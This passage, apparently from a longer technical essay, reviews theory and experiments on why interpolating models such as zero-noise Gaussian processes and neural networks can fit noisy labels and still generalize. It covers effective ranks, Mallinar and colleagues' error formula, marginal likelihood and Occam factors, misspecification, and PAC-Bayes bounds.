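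### Effective rank in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "benign overfitting" in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They asked when the minimum-norm linear predictor can fit noisy labels exactly and still have error close to the noise floor. Their answer depends on the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the data along uncorrelated directions in feature space.

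The same numbers describe a kernel. If the basis functions φᵢ of a Gaussian process are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1 over the inputs, the prior variances of their weights are the kernel's eigenvalues μᵢ. Large eigenvalues usually belong to smooth functions and small ones to functions that vary rapidly.

Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first k:

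rₖ = (Σ μᵢ)/μₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ μᵢ)²/(Σ μᵢ²), with all sums over i > k.

If N equal directions remain, both ranks equal N. If a few of the remaining directions dominate, both are smaller. Now let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R)

to the excess risk, where R is the second rank at k = k*.

The term k*/n comes from ordinary estimation. In the first k* directions, the predictor behaves like a regression with k* weights, and estimating k* weights from n examples always adds about σ²k*/n to the error. The term n/R comes from fitting the remaining noise, which the predictor does with the directions beyond k*. The more of these directions there are, the less each one affects a new prediction.

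The upper bound also has a term that depends on the true function, roughly the squared norm of the true weights times μ₁√(r₀/n). This term is small if the total variance of the features is much less than n times the largest variance. Otherwise the weak directions absorb so much of the signal that the predictor fails to learn it.

These terms explain why a million weak features did less harm than a thousand in the example with 100 cat photographs. With one strong feature and a million weak ones, k* is 1 if b is below 10, so k*/n is 0.01 and n/R is 0.0001. With only 1,000 weak features of the same total variance, n/R rises to 0.1.

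These conditions are hard to meet when the eigenvalues do not change with n. If they fall as i^(−a) for some a above 1, then rₖ is about k/(a − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is proportional to n, and k*/n never shrinks. Among eigenvalues of the form i^(−α)(log i)^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues proved that only those with α = 1 and β > 1, which fall just fast enough to have a finite sum, give benign overfitting. Even then, with β = 2, both noise terms shrink roughly like 1/log n, so going from a million examples to a trillion only halves them.

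Letting the number of features grow with n makes benign overfitting much easier. Even if the original eigenvalues fall exponentially, normally a very bad case, adding the same small variance to each of p directions makes overfitting benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. The added variance acts as a nugget spread over the p directions.

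### A formula for the damage

Mallinar and colleagues covered benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting with one formula. For kernel regression on n examples, it approximates the expected squared error as

E₀(B + σ²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) and Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ).

The number κ solves Σ Lᵢ + s²/κ = n, where s² is the ridge, or in Gaussian process terms the model's noise variance. Each Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the model learns the i-th basis function. B is the squared error from the parts of the true function that the model has not learned, and it goes to zero as n grows. In that limit, E₀ multiplies the noise floor σ².

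When s² is zero, the Lᵢ add up to n, and E₀ depends on how the model spreads this total among them. With N equal eigenvalues, each Lᵢ is n/N, which gives E₀ = N/(N − n). For 100 examples, E₀ is 101 if N is 101, 2 if N is 200, and 1.01 if N is 10,000. E₀ is very large when N is just above n, which is the peak of double descent. When s² is positive, the term s²/κ takes up almost all of the total as n grows, so E₀ tends to 1.

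If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−a), E₀ tends to a. One integration by parts is enough to see this. Treat i as continuous, so that Lᵢ = 1/(1 + κiᵃ), which changes with i at the rate −aLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)/i. Integrating Lᵢ by parts gives

n = Σ Lᵢ ≈ a(Σ Lᵢ − Σ Lᵢ²) = a(n − Σ Lᵢ²),

and dividing n by n − Σ Lᵢ² leaves a. Eigenvalues that fall barely faster than 1/i do little harm, and steeper ones do more.

The table applies the formula to data of fixed dimension d.

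| Model's noise variance | Eigenvalues fall like | Example | Limit of expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | any rate | any standard kernel | σ² |
| Zero | 1/(i log² i) | no well-known kernel | σ² |
| Zero | i^(−(d+1)/d) | Laplacian kernel | (1 + 1/d)σ² |
| Zero | exp(−i^(2/d)) | RBF kernel | infinity |

In ten dimensions, the Laplacian kernel would thus have a limiting excess risk of only about 0.1σ². The RBF kernel is catastrophic because its eigenvalues fall so steeply that the model has to learn roughly n basis functions almost completely, leaving almost none to dilute the noise. Mallinar and colleagues tested the predictions with inputs on a sphere and labels that were pure noise. The RBF kernel's error approached the noise floor with a ridge of 0.1 but diverged without one, while the Laplacian kernel's error without a ridge levelled off above the floor.

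### Why the formula misses the straight-line example

The eigenvalues of the Brownian kernel are 1/((i − ½)²π²), so they fall as i^(−2). The formula then gives a limiting excess risk of σ², but the exact value is 2σ²/3.

The discrepancy comes from an assumption called universality. The formula uses only the eigenvalues and treats the values of the basis functions at each input as independent normal random numbers. For the Brownian kernel, the basis functions are sine waves in a single variable, so the position x determines all their values. The formula therefore leaves out the geometry that makes each prediction a weighted average of the two nearest labels.

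Mallinar and colleagues built an artificial model with independent, normal features, and its error matched aσ² closely with 1,024 examples. With real Laplacian kernels, they found that the excess risk shrank in proportion to 1/d, but they could not tell whether it approached σ²/d or a smaller multiple of 1/d. In one dimension, the Laplacian kernel's mean also approaches straight lines between labels as the data grow, so the excess risk there approaches two-thirds of σ²/d.

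Whether universality holds can affect more than the constant. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) reports a qualitative difference in overfitting that earlier work based on Gaussian features had missed. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that for linear predictors that minimize other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the features are Gaussian. The table is still a good guide to how common kernels behave, but Mallinar and colleagues advise checking the universality assumption for each kernel.

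### Kernels in high dimensions

Liang and Rakhlin studied inputs whose dimension d is of the same order as n. In this setting, the curvature of an ordinary kernel supplies a built-in nugget, and their theorem shows what that is worth. Let λⱼ be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d (with a small correction for the kernel's constant part), and let r be the built-in nugget divided by the kernel's slope at zero. The noise part of their bound is proportional to

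(σ²/d) Σ λⱼ/(r + λⱼ)².

Without a nugget, each direction contributes 1/λⱼ, which is very large for directions in which the data hardly vary. Adding a nugget r limits each contribution to at most 1/(4r).

The second part of the bound, the signal part, concerns the true function and tends to grow with the nugget. Liang and Rakhlin calculated both parts, up to constant factors, for the kernel exp(2⟨x, x′⟩/d) with 500 examples in 100 dimensions. When most of the variation lay in a few directions, r was 0.005, the noise part was 14.3 and the signal part was 0.08. When the variation was spread widely, r was 0.75, the noise part was 0.19 and the signal part was 1.62. In an intermediate case, the noise part was 0.45 and the signal part was 0.75. Using 2,000 examples reduced the noise parts but hardly changed the signal parts.

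Both parts can approach zero for some input distributions. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and a small variance ε in all the others. The noise part is then about d/(nε) and the signal part about ε. Choosing ε near √(d/n) makes both small when n is much larger than d. The theorem thus gives conditions under which interpolation comes close to the noise floor, but high dimension alone does not satisfy them.

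*Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* gives the first example of benign overfitting with the RBF kernel in which the dimension grows more slowly than any power of n. Growth as slow as log n is not enough, at least for inner-product kernels on a sphere. Mallinar and colleagues object that practitioners collect more examples of the same kind of data, so the dimension stays fixed while n grows. This is a fair objection to using these theorems to predict the effect of more data, but the theorems may still describe a dataset with many dimensions and a limited number of examples.

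*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) suggests that interpolation can even be the best choice in such a dataset. It analyses high-dimensional kernels trained by gradient descent on a noisy classification task. The outcome depends on the balance between the kernel's linear part, which learns the signal, and its higher-order parts, which fit the noise. For some kernels, test error keeps falling until the model interpolates, although a different kernel would do better. The exception is at the boundary of this group, where interpolation gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any point in training. A natural reading is that the higher-order parts act as a built-in nugget, which has the right size at the boundary, so stopping early would add regularization that the model does not need.

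### Networks trained to the end and networks stopped early

Mallinar and colleagues looked for the same three outcomes in neural networks. They trained wide residual networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with up to half of the training labels flipped, until the networks interpolated the data. As the training set grew, the error on clean test labels approached a level above zero, which was higher when more training labels were wrong. In a simpler test, a three-layer network had to learn that every point on a sphere belongs to the same class. Even with large training sets and slight label noise, it did not fully learn the rule.

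In the classification experiments, the limiting test error roughly equalled the share of flipped labels. The nearest-neighbour rule and the sign of the straight-line predictor behave the same way. Mallinar and colleagues note that nobody has a theoretical explanation for this pattern in networks.

Early stopping changed the result. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, networks whose training stopped when they did best on held-out data approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. In another experiment, a network was trained on labels with a true mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Its test error fell almost to the noise floor early on, then began to rise once its training error dropped below that floor, which is when it must have started fitting noise. Early-stopped networks do not interpolate, so the closest Gaussian process has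 positive noise variance.

The comparison may be less clear for larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 task in which some examples had random labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that shallow models got worse late in training, but larger and deeper convolutional networks hardly needed early stopping, even after fitting all the random labels. Fitting the noise therefore did little extra damage at that sample size, but these networks could still be tempered, since their error might not reach the noise floor with more data.

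*Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound on a network's error when an adversary changes a fixed share of the training labels by a limited amount. The bound includes a term proportional to that share, so it allows tempered overfitting. Because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that tempered overfitting must occur.

### What the RBF kernel does on images

In a fixed dimension, the RBF kernel that Wilson and Izmailov used on CIFAR-10 has the worst limit in the table, but that limit may be irrelevant to whether its overfitting is benign at any sample size people can collect. Mallinar and colleagues found that the RBF kernel needed more examples in higher dimensions before its error began to diverge, and they saw no sign of divergence with a million examples on a 1,000-dimensional sphere. On the 784-pixel digits of MNIST, label noise harmed the RBF kernel more than the Laplacian kernel,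 but the overfitting did not look catastrophic. CIFAR-10 has more dimensions than the sphere or MNIST, with 3,072 pixel values per picture, and only 50,000 training pictures.

The effective dimension of images may be lower than the number of coordinates, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Even so, experiments suggest that a zero-noise Gaussian process on images behaves like a tempered predictor at the sample sizes tested so far. This fits Wilson's description, in which accuracy declines steadily as the share of altered labels rises, although a result at one sample size cannot establish what happens as the sample size grows without limit.

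The Gaussian process example supports "benign overfitting" in Wilson's sense, that a model can fit pure noise and still generalize well on structured data, and the claim that a model can fit many wrong labels and still predict far better than chance. It supports vanishing excess risk only for kernels with a nugget or suitably narrow spikes, or for data whose dimension grows with the number of examples and whose variances have the right pattern. With a standard kernel and data of fixed dimension, the model needs a positive noise variance to reach the noise floor, and then it no longer fits every label.

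## Whether Bayesian inference explains the result

With a standard kernel and zero noise variance, a Gaussian process can fit many wrong labels and still predict far better than chance. Wilson and Izmailov's Bayesian explanation is that the prior gives some probability to every labelling, but much more to labellings that follow a pattern. Gaussian processes are well suited to testing this explanation because their marginal likelihood has an exact formula.

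### The marginal likelihood of two labels

The formula gives the log density of the n training labels under the model:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term, the fit term, becomes more negative when the labels go against the correlations in the kernel. The second, the volume term, contains the determinant, whose square root is proportional to the volume of the region of label space that holds a fixed share of the prior probability. A prior that spreads over a larger region has a lower density within it, so the volume term offsets the benefit of its flexibility. The last term depends only on n.

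For the two nearly identical photographs from earlier, with prior variances of 1, a covariance of 0.9 and s² = 0, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which makes the volume term 0.83. The constant is −1.84, and neither term depends on the labels.

| Labels | Training error | Fit term | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.53 | −1.53 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −10.00 | −11.01 |

The posterior mean passes exactly through both labels in each case, but the density of the agreeing pair is about 13,000 times that of the conflicting pair. The model can fit noise, but its prior makes noise very improbable. Without the correlation, both pairs would have a log density of −2.84. The correlation shrinks the region the prior covers to 44% of its former area, which raises the density of agreeing labels by a factor of 3.7 and lowers that of conflicting labels by a factor of about 3,500.

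At zero noise, the posterior mean fits every label exactly, so "fit term" is a misleading name. The term equals minus half the squared norm of the interpolating function. For a fixed kernel, the marginal likelihood therefore ranks labellings by how rough a function must be to fit them.

### Occam factors

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), calls the marginal likelihood the "evidence" and approximates it as the likelihood of the best fit multiplied by an Occam factor. With a single weight, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior is uniform over an interval of length 100 and the data narrow it to an interval of length 1, the factor is 0.01, as if the data had eliminated all but one of 100 submodels. A model that fits only when its weights are finely tuned has a small Occam factor. MacKay points out that, unlike the VC dimension,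 the factor depends on the data, so it can penalize the same model mildly on one set of labels and severely on another.

For a model that interpolates, the Occam factor accounts for the whole difference in marginal likelihood between labellings. If the noise variance is tiny, the best fit has almost no error on any labels, so its likelihood is nearly the same for all of them. The widths of a Gaussian process's posterior don't depend on the labels either. The factor of 13,000 therefore comes from the prior density at the best-fitting weights, which are much farther from zero when the labels conflict.

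In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) applied Occam factors to the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues had posed. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, on 800 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. The classifier had 785 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of images, but with weak regularization it still memorized random labels perfectly. When trained on the true labels, it predicted new digits well.

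They then estimated the classifier's marginal likelihood and compared it with that of a null model, which gives each label a probability of one half. For random labels, the null model had the higher marginal likelihood at every strength of regularization. For true labels, the classifier had the higher marginal likelihood at intermediate strengths, and its marginal likelihood was highest where its probabilities for test digits were best. The marginal likelihood, estimated from the training data alone, therefore distinguished between labels the classifier could learn and labels it could only memorize.

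However, the null model also had a higher marginal likelihood than the weakly regularized classifier on true labels. That classifier fitted the training set almost perfectly and classified most test digits correctly, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. More regularization improved its probabilities without significantly improving its accuracy. So the marginal likelihood explains why a suitably regularized classifier generalizes from true labels, but not why the nearly interpolating classifier is accurate.

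### Large models with a sensible prior

Rasmussen and Ghahramani showed in *Occam's Razor* (2000) that whether the marginal likelihood penalizes parameters depends on the prior, though people often take Occam's razor to mean that it does. They fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. The order of a model was its highest frequency, and the prior variance of the weights at frequency d was proportional to d^(−γ).

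With γ = 0, all frequencies had the same prior variance, and the marginal likelihood peaked at about order 6. With γ = 3, the marginal likelihood rose until the model was complex enough and then stayed flat, and the predictions hardly changed as more waves were added. The order-6 model with γ = 0 predicted a spurious dip between two clusters of points with high confidence, while the large models with γ = 3 had more reasonable error bars.

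If the variances are equal and their total is fixed, the covariance between two different inputs is an average of cosines of many frequencies, which tends to zero as the order grows. The limiting kernel is a pure nugget with no smooth part, so the model cannot learn anything about one input from data at another. With γ = 3, the high frequencies have so little variance that the limit is a distribution over fairly smooth functions.

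Rasmussen and Ghahramani produced the same kind of peak with equal variances and removed it by changing only the prior, which supports Wilson's description of Bishop's polynomial example as "an artifact of a bad prior". Occam's razor still applied, but to functions rather than parameters, since with the order fixed at 200 the marginal likelihood was highest near γ = 3. MacKay took a similar view in a blog exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). He agreed that people should use "models the size of a house" and added that honest Bayesian modelling embodies the razor anyway.

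Much of the razor's reputation for counting parameters comes from an approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts ½ log n from the log likelihood for each parameter. With 100 examples that is 2.3, so each extra parameter divides the estimated marginal likelihood by ten. But a coefficient whose prior variance is nearly zero barely lowers the exact marginal likelihood, because its posterior is about as wide as its prior. *Bayesian Double Descent* points out that the approximation is poor in general when parameters outnumber examples, which is the relevant case for interpolation.

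### A sum of predictions

The chain rule of probability splits the marginal likelihood into a series of predictions:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each term measures how well the model predicts one label given the earlier ones. For both photographs, the first label contributes −1.42. Given a first label of 1, the model predicts the second with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44. A second label of 1 contributes −0.11, but a label of −1 is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean and contributes −9.59. The factor of 13,000 comes entirely from this difference in the second term.

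This is why the marginal likelihood tracks generalization even though it uses only training data. Random labels have a low marginal likelihood because earlier labels carry no information about later ones, and a model that assumes they do assigns high probability to wrong labels.

The same formula shows how the marginal likelihood can mislead. Early terms count as much as late ones, but only the late ones resemble predictions from a model fitted to the full dataset. Lotfi, Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. The most detailed criticism of the marginal likelihood as a guide to generalization therefore comes from the same people who used it to explain the Gaussian process results.

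Their simplest example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Once the prior is wide, making its standard deviation ten times larger lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3, no matter how many data points follow. After a few dozen points, the two priors give nearly the same predictions.

In a second example, they generated 100 points from a sum of waves of order 9 and compared models of order 3 and order 9, both with the same prior variance for every weight. The order-9 model predicted new points better once it had more than 50 examples. But its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the order-3 model, because the order-9 model had predicted the first few points badly. The wrong model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. An order-9 model whose prior variances shrank with frequency predicted well from the start and did not have this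 problem, which agrees with Rasmussen and Ghahramani.

Real networks can show the same mismatch. Lotfi and colleagues ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by estimated marginal likelihood and by test accuracy. With a narrow prior on the weights, the two rankings agreed to some extent. As the prior widened, the correlation became negative, although the prior's width had little effect on accuracy. Part of the mismatch comes from the estimate, a Laplace approximation that treats the posterior as a single normal distribution and penalizes large networks heavily. Tuning the prior's width often restored a positive correlation, but not for every family of networks.

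They partly remedy this by dropping the early terms and keeping only the predictions made after the model has seen most of the data. This conditional marginal likelihood was highest for the order-9 model and correlated positively with network accuracy whether the prior was narrow or wide. Searching over too many priors can still cause overfitting. MacKay had described the extreme case, in which the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be has an enormous marginal likelihood but is useless for prediction.

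These problems mostly affect comparisons between models. They matter less for the CIFAR-10 curves, in which the marginal likelihood falls as more labels are altered, because those curves compare different labels under one kind of model. If the prior stays the same, the first label is about equally probable in every version of the data, so the marginal likelihood falls because later labels are harder to predict. The curves therefore support the claim that Gaussian processes favour structured labels, but they can't show whether a Gaussian process or a network will be more accurate.

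### Averaging and double descent

Bayesian prediction also averages over the posterior instead of choosing one function. Wilson and Izmailov found that averaging removed double descent in their residual networks only when they sampled around several solutions. With SWAG, which samples around one solution, the peak in test error was smaller but still clear when 20% of the labels were reshuffled. With their own method, MultiSWAG, the peak faded as they sampled around more solutions.

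A natural explanation is that networks near the peak make large errors that differ from one training run to the next, so averaging their predictions cancels many of them. The marginal likelihood can't measure this benefit. Lotfi and colleagues show that its logarithm equals the average log likelihood of single functions drawn from the posterior, minus a penalty for how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Neither term measures whether those functions make different mistakes on new inputs. The Bayesian account therefore combines two separate explanations, one based on which functions the prior makes more probable and one on averaging.

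Averaging does not help a zero-noise Gaussian process in the same way. Its posterior mean is already the average over all the interpolating functions, and that average is the minimum-norm interpolant, which can have a double descent peak of its own. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) proves a result of this kind for networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. The data are noisy labels from a linear function, and the posterior assumes zero noise. When the number of examples is α times the number of input coordinates, with α at least 1, the error is

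σ²/(α − 1),

where σ² is the true noise variance. With 200 examples in 100 dimensions, the error is σ². With 110 examples it is 10σ², and with 100 it is infinite. It also diverges as α approaches 1 from below. Exact Bayesian averaging leaves the peak in place because the noise variance is wrong.

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (2022). They proved that if the squared error of the posterior mean has a double descent peak, the error of the full posterior prediction has one too when the assumed noise variance is small enough. Raising the assumed noise reduced the peak in their experiments. To rule out double descent, a model therefore needs a reasonable noise assumption as well as a reasonable prior and averaging.

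Neither line of work has settled the question for deep networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) treats Wilson and Izmailov's result as an empirical observation and says that no existing mathematical analysis has been shown to explain double descent in full generality.

### The misspecification objection

The main objection to the Bayesian explanation is that correct Bayesian inference does not normally interpolate noisy labels. Suppose the true function is a draw from the prior and the labels have independent normal errors with variance σ² > 0. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error is then the posterior mean with s² = σ², which does not pass through the labels. Setting s² = 0 assumes that the labels have no errors, so a zero-noise process fitted to noisy labels is misspecified. It is also usually less accurate than the process with s² =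 σ², as in the earlier example with the Brownian kernel.

The zero-noise process also underestimates uncertainty near its data. Suppose a model with prior variance 1 is fitted to one label, and a new input has a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. At zero noise, the model's standard deviation for the new label is 0.14. If each label has an error with variance 0.25, the difference between the prediction and the new label has a standard deviation of about 0.72, five times the model's value.

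A Bayesian who compared noise variances by marginal likelihood, which is supposed to explain interpolation, would discover the mistake and stop interpolating. For the two photographs, raising s² from 0 to 1 changes the log density of agreeing labels from −1.53 to −2.76, and that of conflicting labels from −11.01 to −3.33. The density of agreeing labels is therefore 3.4 times higher with zero noise, but that of conflicting labels is about 2,200 times higher under the noisy model. If 10% of labels are wrong, about 18 of every 100 such pairs conflict, so over 100 unrelated pairs the noisy model's log marginal likelihood would be higher by about 37.

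In Wilson's polynomial example, the model likewise interpolates because the modeller chose a low noise variance. The prior determines which interpolating curve results, but it doesn't explain why the model interpolates.

Wilson and Izmailov answer complaints about misspecification by saying that every model is misspecified. They defend tempering, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/T before applying Bayes' rule. In Gaussian process regression this multiplies the noise variance by T, so zero noise is the limit as T goes to zero. They argue that it would be surprising if T = 1 were exactly the best choice for any realistic model. That is a good reason to tune T, for example on held-out data, but if many of the held-out labels were wrong, tuning would not drive T to zero. The misspecification objection is much weaker for the original CIFAR-10 labels. If few of them are wrong, a noise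 variance near zero is close to correct, and interpolating the labels is close to the result of applying Bayes' rule.

### Putting the noise in the prior

The best reply to the objection is that a model can account for noise in the prior instead of the likelihood, by adding a nugget to the kernel. This changes neither the predictions at new inputs nor the marginal likelihood, so the calculation for the 100 pairs favours the nugget just as strongly. Interpolation is therefore compatible with correct Bayesian inference. The objection applies to models that leave noise out of both the prior and the likelihood.

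A model can also acquire a nugget without anyone adding one. Hodgkinson and colleagues considered a model that assumed too little noise, fitted to labels that were pure noise with variance 1, with the number of input dimensions growing in proportion to the number of examples. They proved that if one tunes the scale of the prior to maximize the marginal likelihood, the marginal likelihood improves steadily as dimensions are added. In an experiment on features from CT scans, the marginal likelihood also improved when they added columns of random numbers to the first 30 features. Adding columns of zeros or copies of existing features did not have this effect.

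The linear kernel x·x′/d shows why meaningless inputs can help. Very many independent coordinates act like the million weak features in the cat example, so the kernel matrix is nearly the identity. If the model assumes a noise variance of 0.1, their formula for the best prior variance tends to 0.9, and the two add up to the true label variance of 1. The extra dimensions therefore act as a nugget, supplying exactly the noise variance missing from the likelihood. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) suggests that something similar may hold for any class of overparametrized models, with the marginal likelihood rising with dimension under suitable priors.

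A higher marginal likelihood in this setting does not mean better predictions, because the theorem's labels contain no signal. When there is a signal, good predictions also require a nugget of the right size. A modeller can tune an explicit nugget, but the one built into an RBF kernel depends on the length scale and the geometry of the inputs.

Bayesian inference therefore explains why a Gaussian process can fit wrong labels and still predict well when its kernel contains roughly the right amount of noise. For the zero-noise RBF process on CIFAR-10, it explains why the true labels are more likely under the prior than shuffled ones, but not how much accuracy the process loses by fitting wrong labels. The marginal likelihood scores a whole set of labels and is not an error rate, so turning it into a limit on expected error requires a PAC-Bayes bound.

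## Whether PAC-Bayes and simplicity bounds explain the result

Wilson relies on two bounds that limit expected error to the training error plus a penalty, which depends on a prior over functions fixed before seeing the data. The countable hypothesis bound applies to a single function, and the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a distribution over functions.

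### A bound for one function

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and we assign a prior probability P(h) to every function h in a countable set, so that the probabilities add up to at most one. Let R(h) be the expected error of h and R̂(h) its error on n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the set satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

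The proof starts with one fixed function h, for which Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more to exp(−2nt²). We choose t separately for each function so that this limit equals δP(h), and solving for t gives the square root above. Since the prior probabilities add up to at most one, the chance that the bound fails for at least one function is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for whichever function training selects.

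Interpolating functions have a sharper version. A function with expected error ε fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δP(h) gives, for every function with zero training error,

ln(1/(1 − R(h))) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give a slightly looser form with R(h) itself on the left.

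We can define the prior with a file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another. If a function's file has L bits, we give the function probability 2^(−L), and these probabilities sum to at most one. For large n the δ term is negligible, so an interpolating function whose file takes b bits per training example has an expected error of at most about 1 − 2^(−b). With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.1 for a one-kilobyte file and 0.67 for a ten-kilobyte file. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1.6 million parameters. Storing them at 32 bits each takes more than 1,000 bits per example, which makes the bound indistinguishable from 1.

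A useful bound therefore requires compression. Wilson's procedure is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, save the network in as few bits as possible and put the file size into the formula. The file size doesn't include the program that loads the network, because that program doesn't depend on the data.

The bound does not depend on the number of functions in the set. Suppose we start with a thousand functions and add an infinite list of others that can fit any labels on any number of inputs. If we give the new functions half of the total probability, the penalty for each old function rises by one bit, while the VC dimension of the set rises from at most 9 to infinity. The bound suits Wilson's argument because a model can include functions that fit pure noise with hardly any change to the guarantee for its simpler functions.

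### A bound for a distribution over functions

A Gaussian process with a standard kernel gives every single function a prior probability of zero, so the countable bound is useless for it. The PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single function with a distribution Q, from which we draw a function at random to make each prediction. Valle-Pérez and Louis give the standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

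kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2n)) / (n − 1).

Here R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the training and expected errors averaged over Q, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. When the training error is zero, kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) equals ln(1/(1 − R(Q))), as in the bound for a single interpolating function. KL(Q‖P) is the log of the ratio of a function's probability under Q to its probability under the prior P, averaged over Q.

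Spreading Q over many functions lowers the penalty. Suppose a thousand functions fit the data and each has a prior probability of one in a million. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, the penalty is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If Q is spread evenly over all thousand, the penalty is ln(1,000), or 6.9, because together they have a prior probability of one in a thousand. Again, the penalty does not depend on the size of the whole class.

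For a Gaussian process classifier, let Q be the prior restricted to functions that classify every training example correctly. The penalty is then minus the log of the prior probability of the training labels, which is the marginal likelihood. Because the marginal likelihood is a product of n predictive probabilities, the bound on expected error is about one minus their geometric mean. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the bound is about 0.1.

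Wilson credits Germain and colleagues (2016) with the general link between PAC-Bayes bounds and the marginal likelihood. The log loss of a function on an example is minus the log of the probability it assigns to the correct label. For any Q, the total log loss averaged over Q, plus KL(Q‖P), is at least −log p(y), the negative log marginal likelihood, with equality when Q is the Bayesian posterior. A PAC-Bayes bound on the log loss that adds these two terms is therefore lowest at the posterior, and its value there falls as the marginal likelihood rises.

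On this reading, the falling marginal likelihood in Wilson's CIFAR-10 figure corresponds to a rising bound as the share of altered labels grows. The figure does not show the bound's values, which matter because a bound can rise as more labels are altered and still be above the error of random guessing at every share.

### Values for trained networks

McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998, but useful values for deep networks came much later. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy searched a large family of Gaussian distributions over a network's weights for one with a low bound. The bound they obtained for MNIST digits was below the trivial limit of 1 with true labels and vacuous with random labels, as it should be. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that this bound limits the average error when the weights are randomly perturbed, not the error of the original network.

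Another approach is to compress the network. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) proved, with at least 95% confidence, an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 classification error of a model with millions of parameters. Zhang's small Inception network had a measured test error of 11% with regularizers and 14% without. These are different networks, but the comparison shows that a bound can be close to observed errors.

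With a prior chosen without any of the 50,000 pictures, the formula for interpolating functions gives a bound of 16.6% only if the network fits into about 13,000 bits (1.6 kilobytes). The requirement is weaker if the prior is chosen using part of the training data and the bound is computed on the rest. Such a bound is valid, but it measures only what the network learned from the rest of the data. Wilson does not state which kind of prior produced the 16.6% bound.

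One objection is that these bounds describe an artificially compressed network. Wilson answers that confining a network's weights to a low-dimensional linear subspace, a common way to compress it, often reduces accuracy only slightly. The bounds can also improve as a network grows, because larger networks are often more compressible after training. In the second descent of a double descent curve, larger networks have about the same training error but compress to smaller files, so the bound falls along with the test error.

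Later work extended the bounds to language models, which required new versions of the theorems because the usual loss, in bits per token, has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent. Wilson cites useful bounds from Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) for models with up to billions of parameters. The more recent of these do not compress the parameters into a smaller space, and the 2025 work also reproduces the rate at which larger models improve with more data. But many language models have fewer parameters than training tokens, so these bounds show that the method applies widely but do not test it on models that interpolate noisy labels.

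As Wilson says, the theorems are older than the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But much of the evidence that the theorems give useful values for deep networks is newer than those experiments, so in 2016 a critic could reasonably say that nobody had shown these bounds to work for networks as large as the ones Zhang and colleagues used.

### Values for Gaussian processes

Valle-Pérez and Louis provide the most relevant evidence for the Gaussian process example, because they calculate their PAC-Bayes bound from the marginal likelihood of a network's infinite-width Gaussian process. They then compare the bound with the test error of an ordinary trained network.

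They also prove that their bound holds for nearly every function drawn from the posterior, not only on average. Because they work with functions instead of weights, the bound doesn't penalize differences between weights that don't change the function. Many weight settings give the same function, so a trained network's weights can lie far from the prior even when its function is fairly probable under it. The penalty for functions is never larger than for weights.

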